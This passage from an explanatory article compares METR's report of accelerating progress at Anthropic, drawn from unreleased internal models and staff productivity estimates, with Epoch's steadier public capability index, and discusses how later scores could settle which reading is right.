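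One estimate in the report seems to suggest a stronger loop. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The 15 per cent threshold happens to require a twelvefold rise in research effort over 16 ECI points, but the internal model is presumably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be smaller than the threshold requires. METR also treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If employees had really become 12 times as productive and the company only twice as fast, most of the employees' gain must not have carried over to the company's speed.

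### Epoch's steady line

Public data show steadier progress. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress sped up by about 90 per cent in 2024 and that the best score has since risen by roughly 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was close to that trend, at about 16 points a year. If every five points double the length of task that a system can do, a steady 14 points a year means that task lengths double about every four months.

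The change in 2024 doesn't easily fit a simple account of self-improvement, because AI systems were doing little AI research then. The pace can therefore nearly double for other reasons. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had released several strong models within a few months, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that another acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. In September, Naam still saw no sign of one.

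Epoch's line and METR's finding can both be right. Epoch can score only models that outsiders can use, and its line follows the best score from any company. METR looked only at Anthropic and included models that the company finished training between July and October and kept internal. Mowshowitz says the acceleration is hard to see without those models. The two indices also differ, since Anthropic calculates its own.

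Future scores can show how much of the difference comes from the unreleased models. Epoch's trend is 14 points a year, so if the whole frontier sped up 1.9 times, it would rise by about 27 points a year. If the public trend stays near 14 after Anthropic and its rivals have released their current internal models, the speed-up will look specific to Anthropic or to its index. If the trend gets close to 27, Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating will be out of date, and the next question will be whether the pace stays there or keeps rising.
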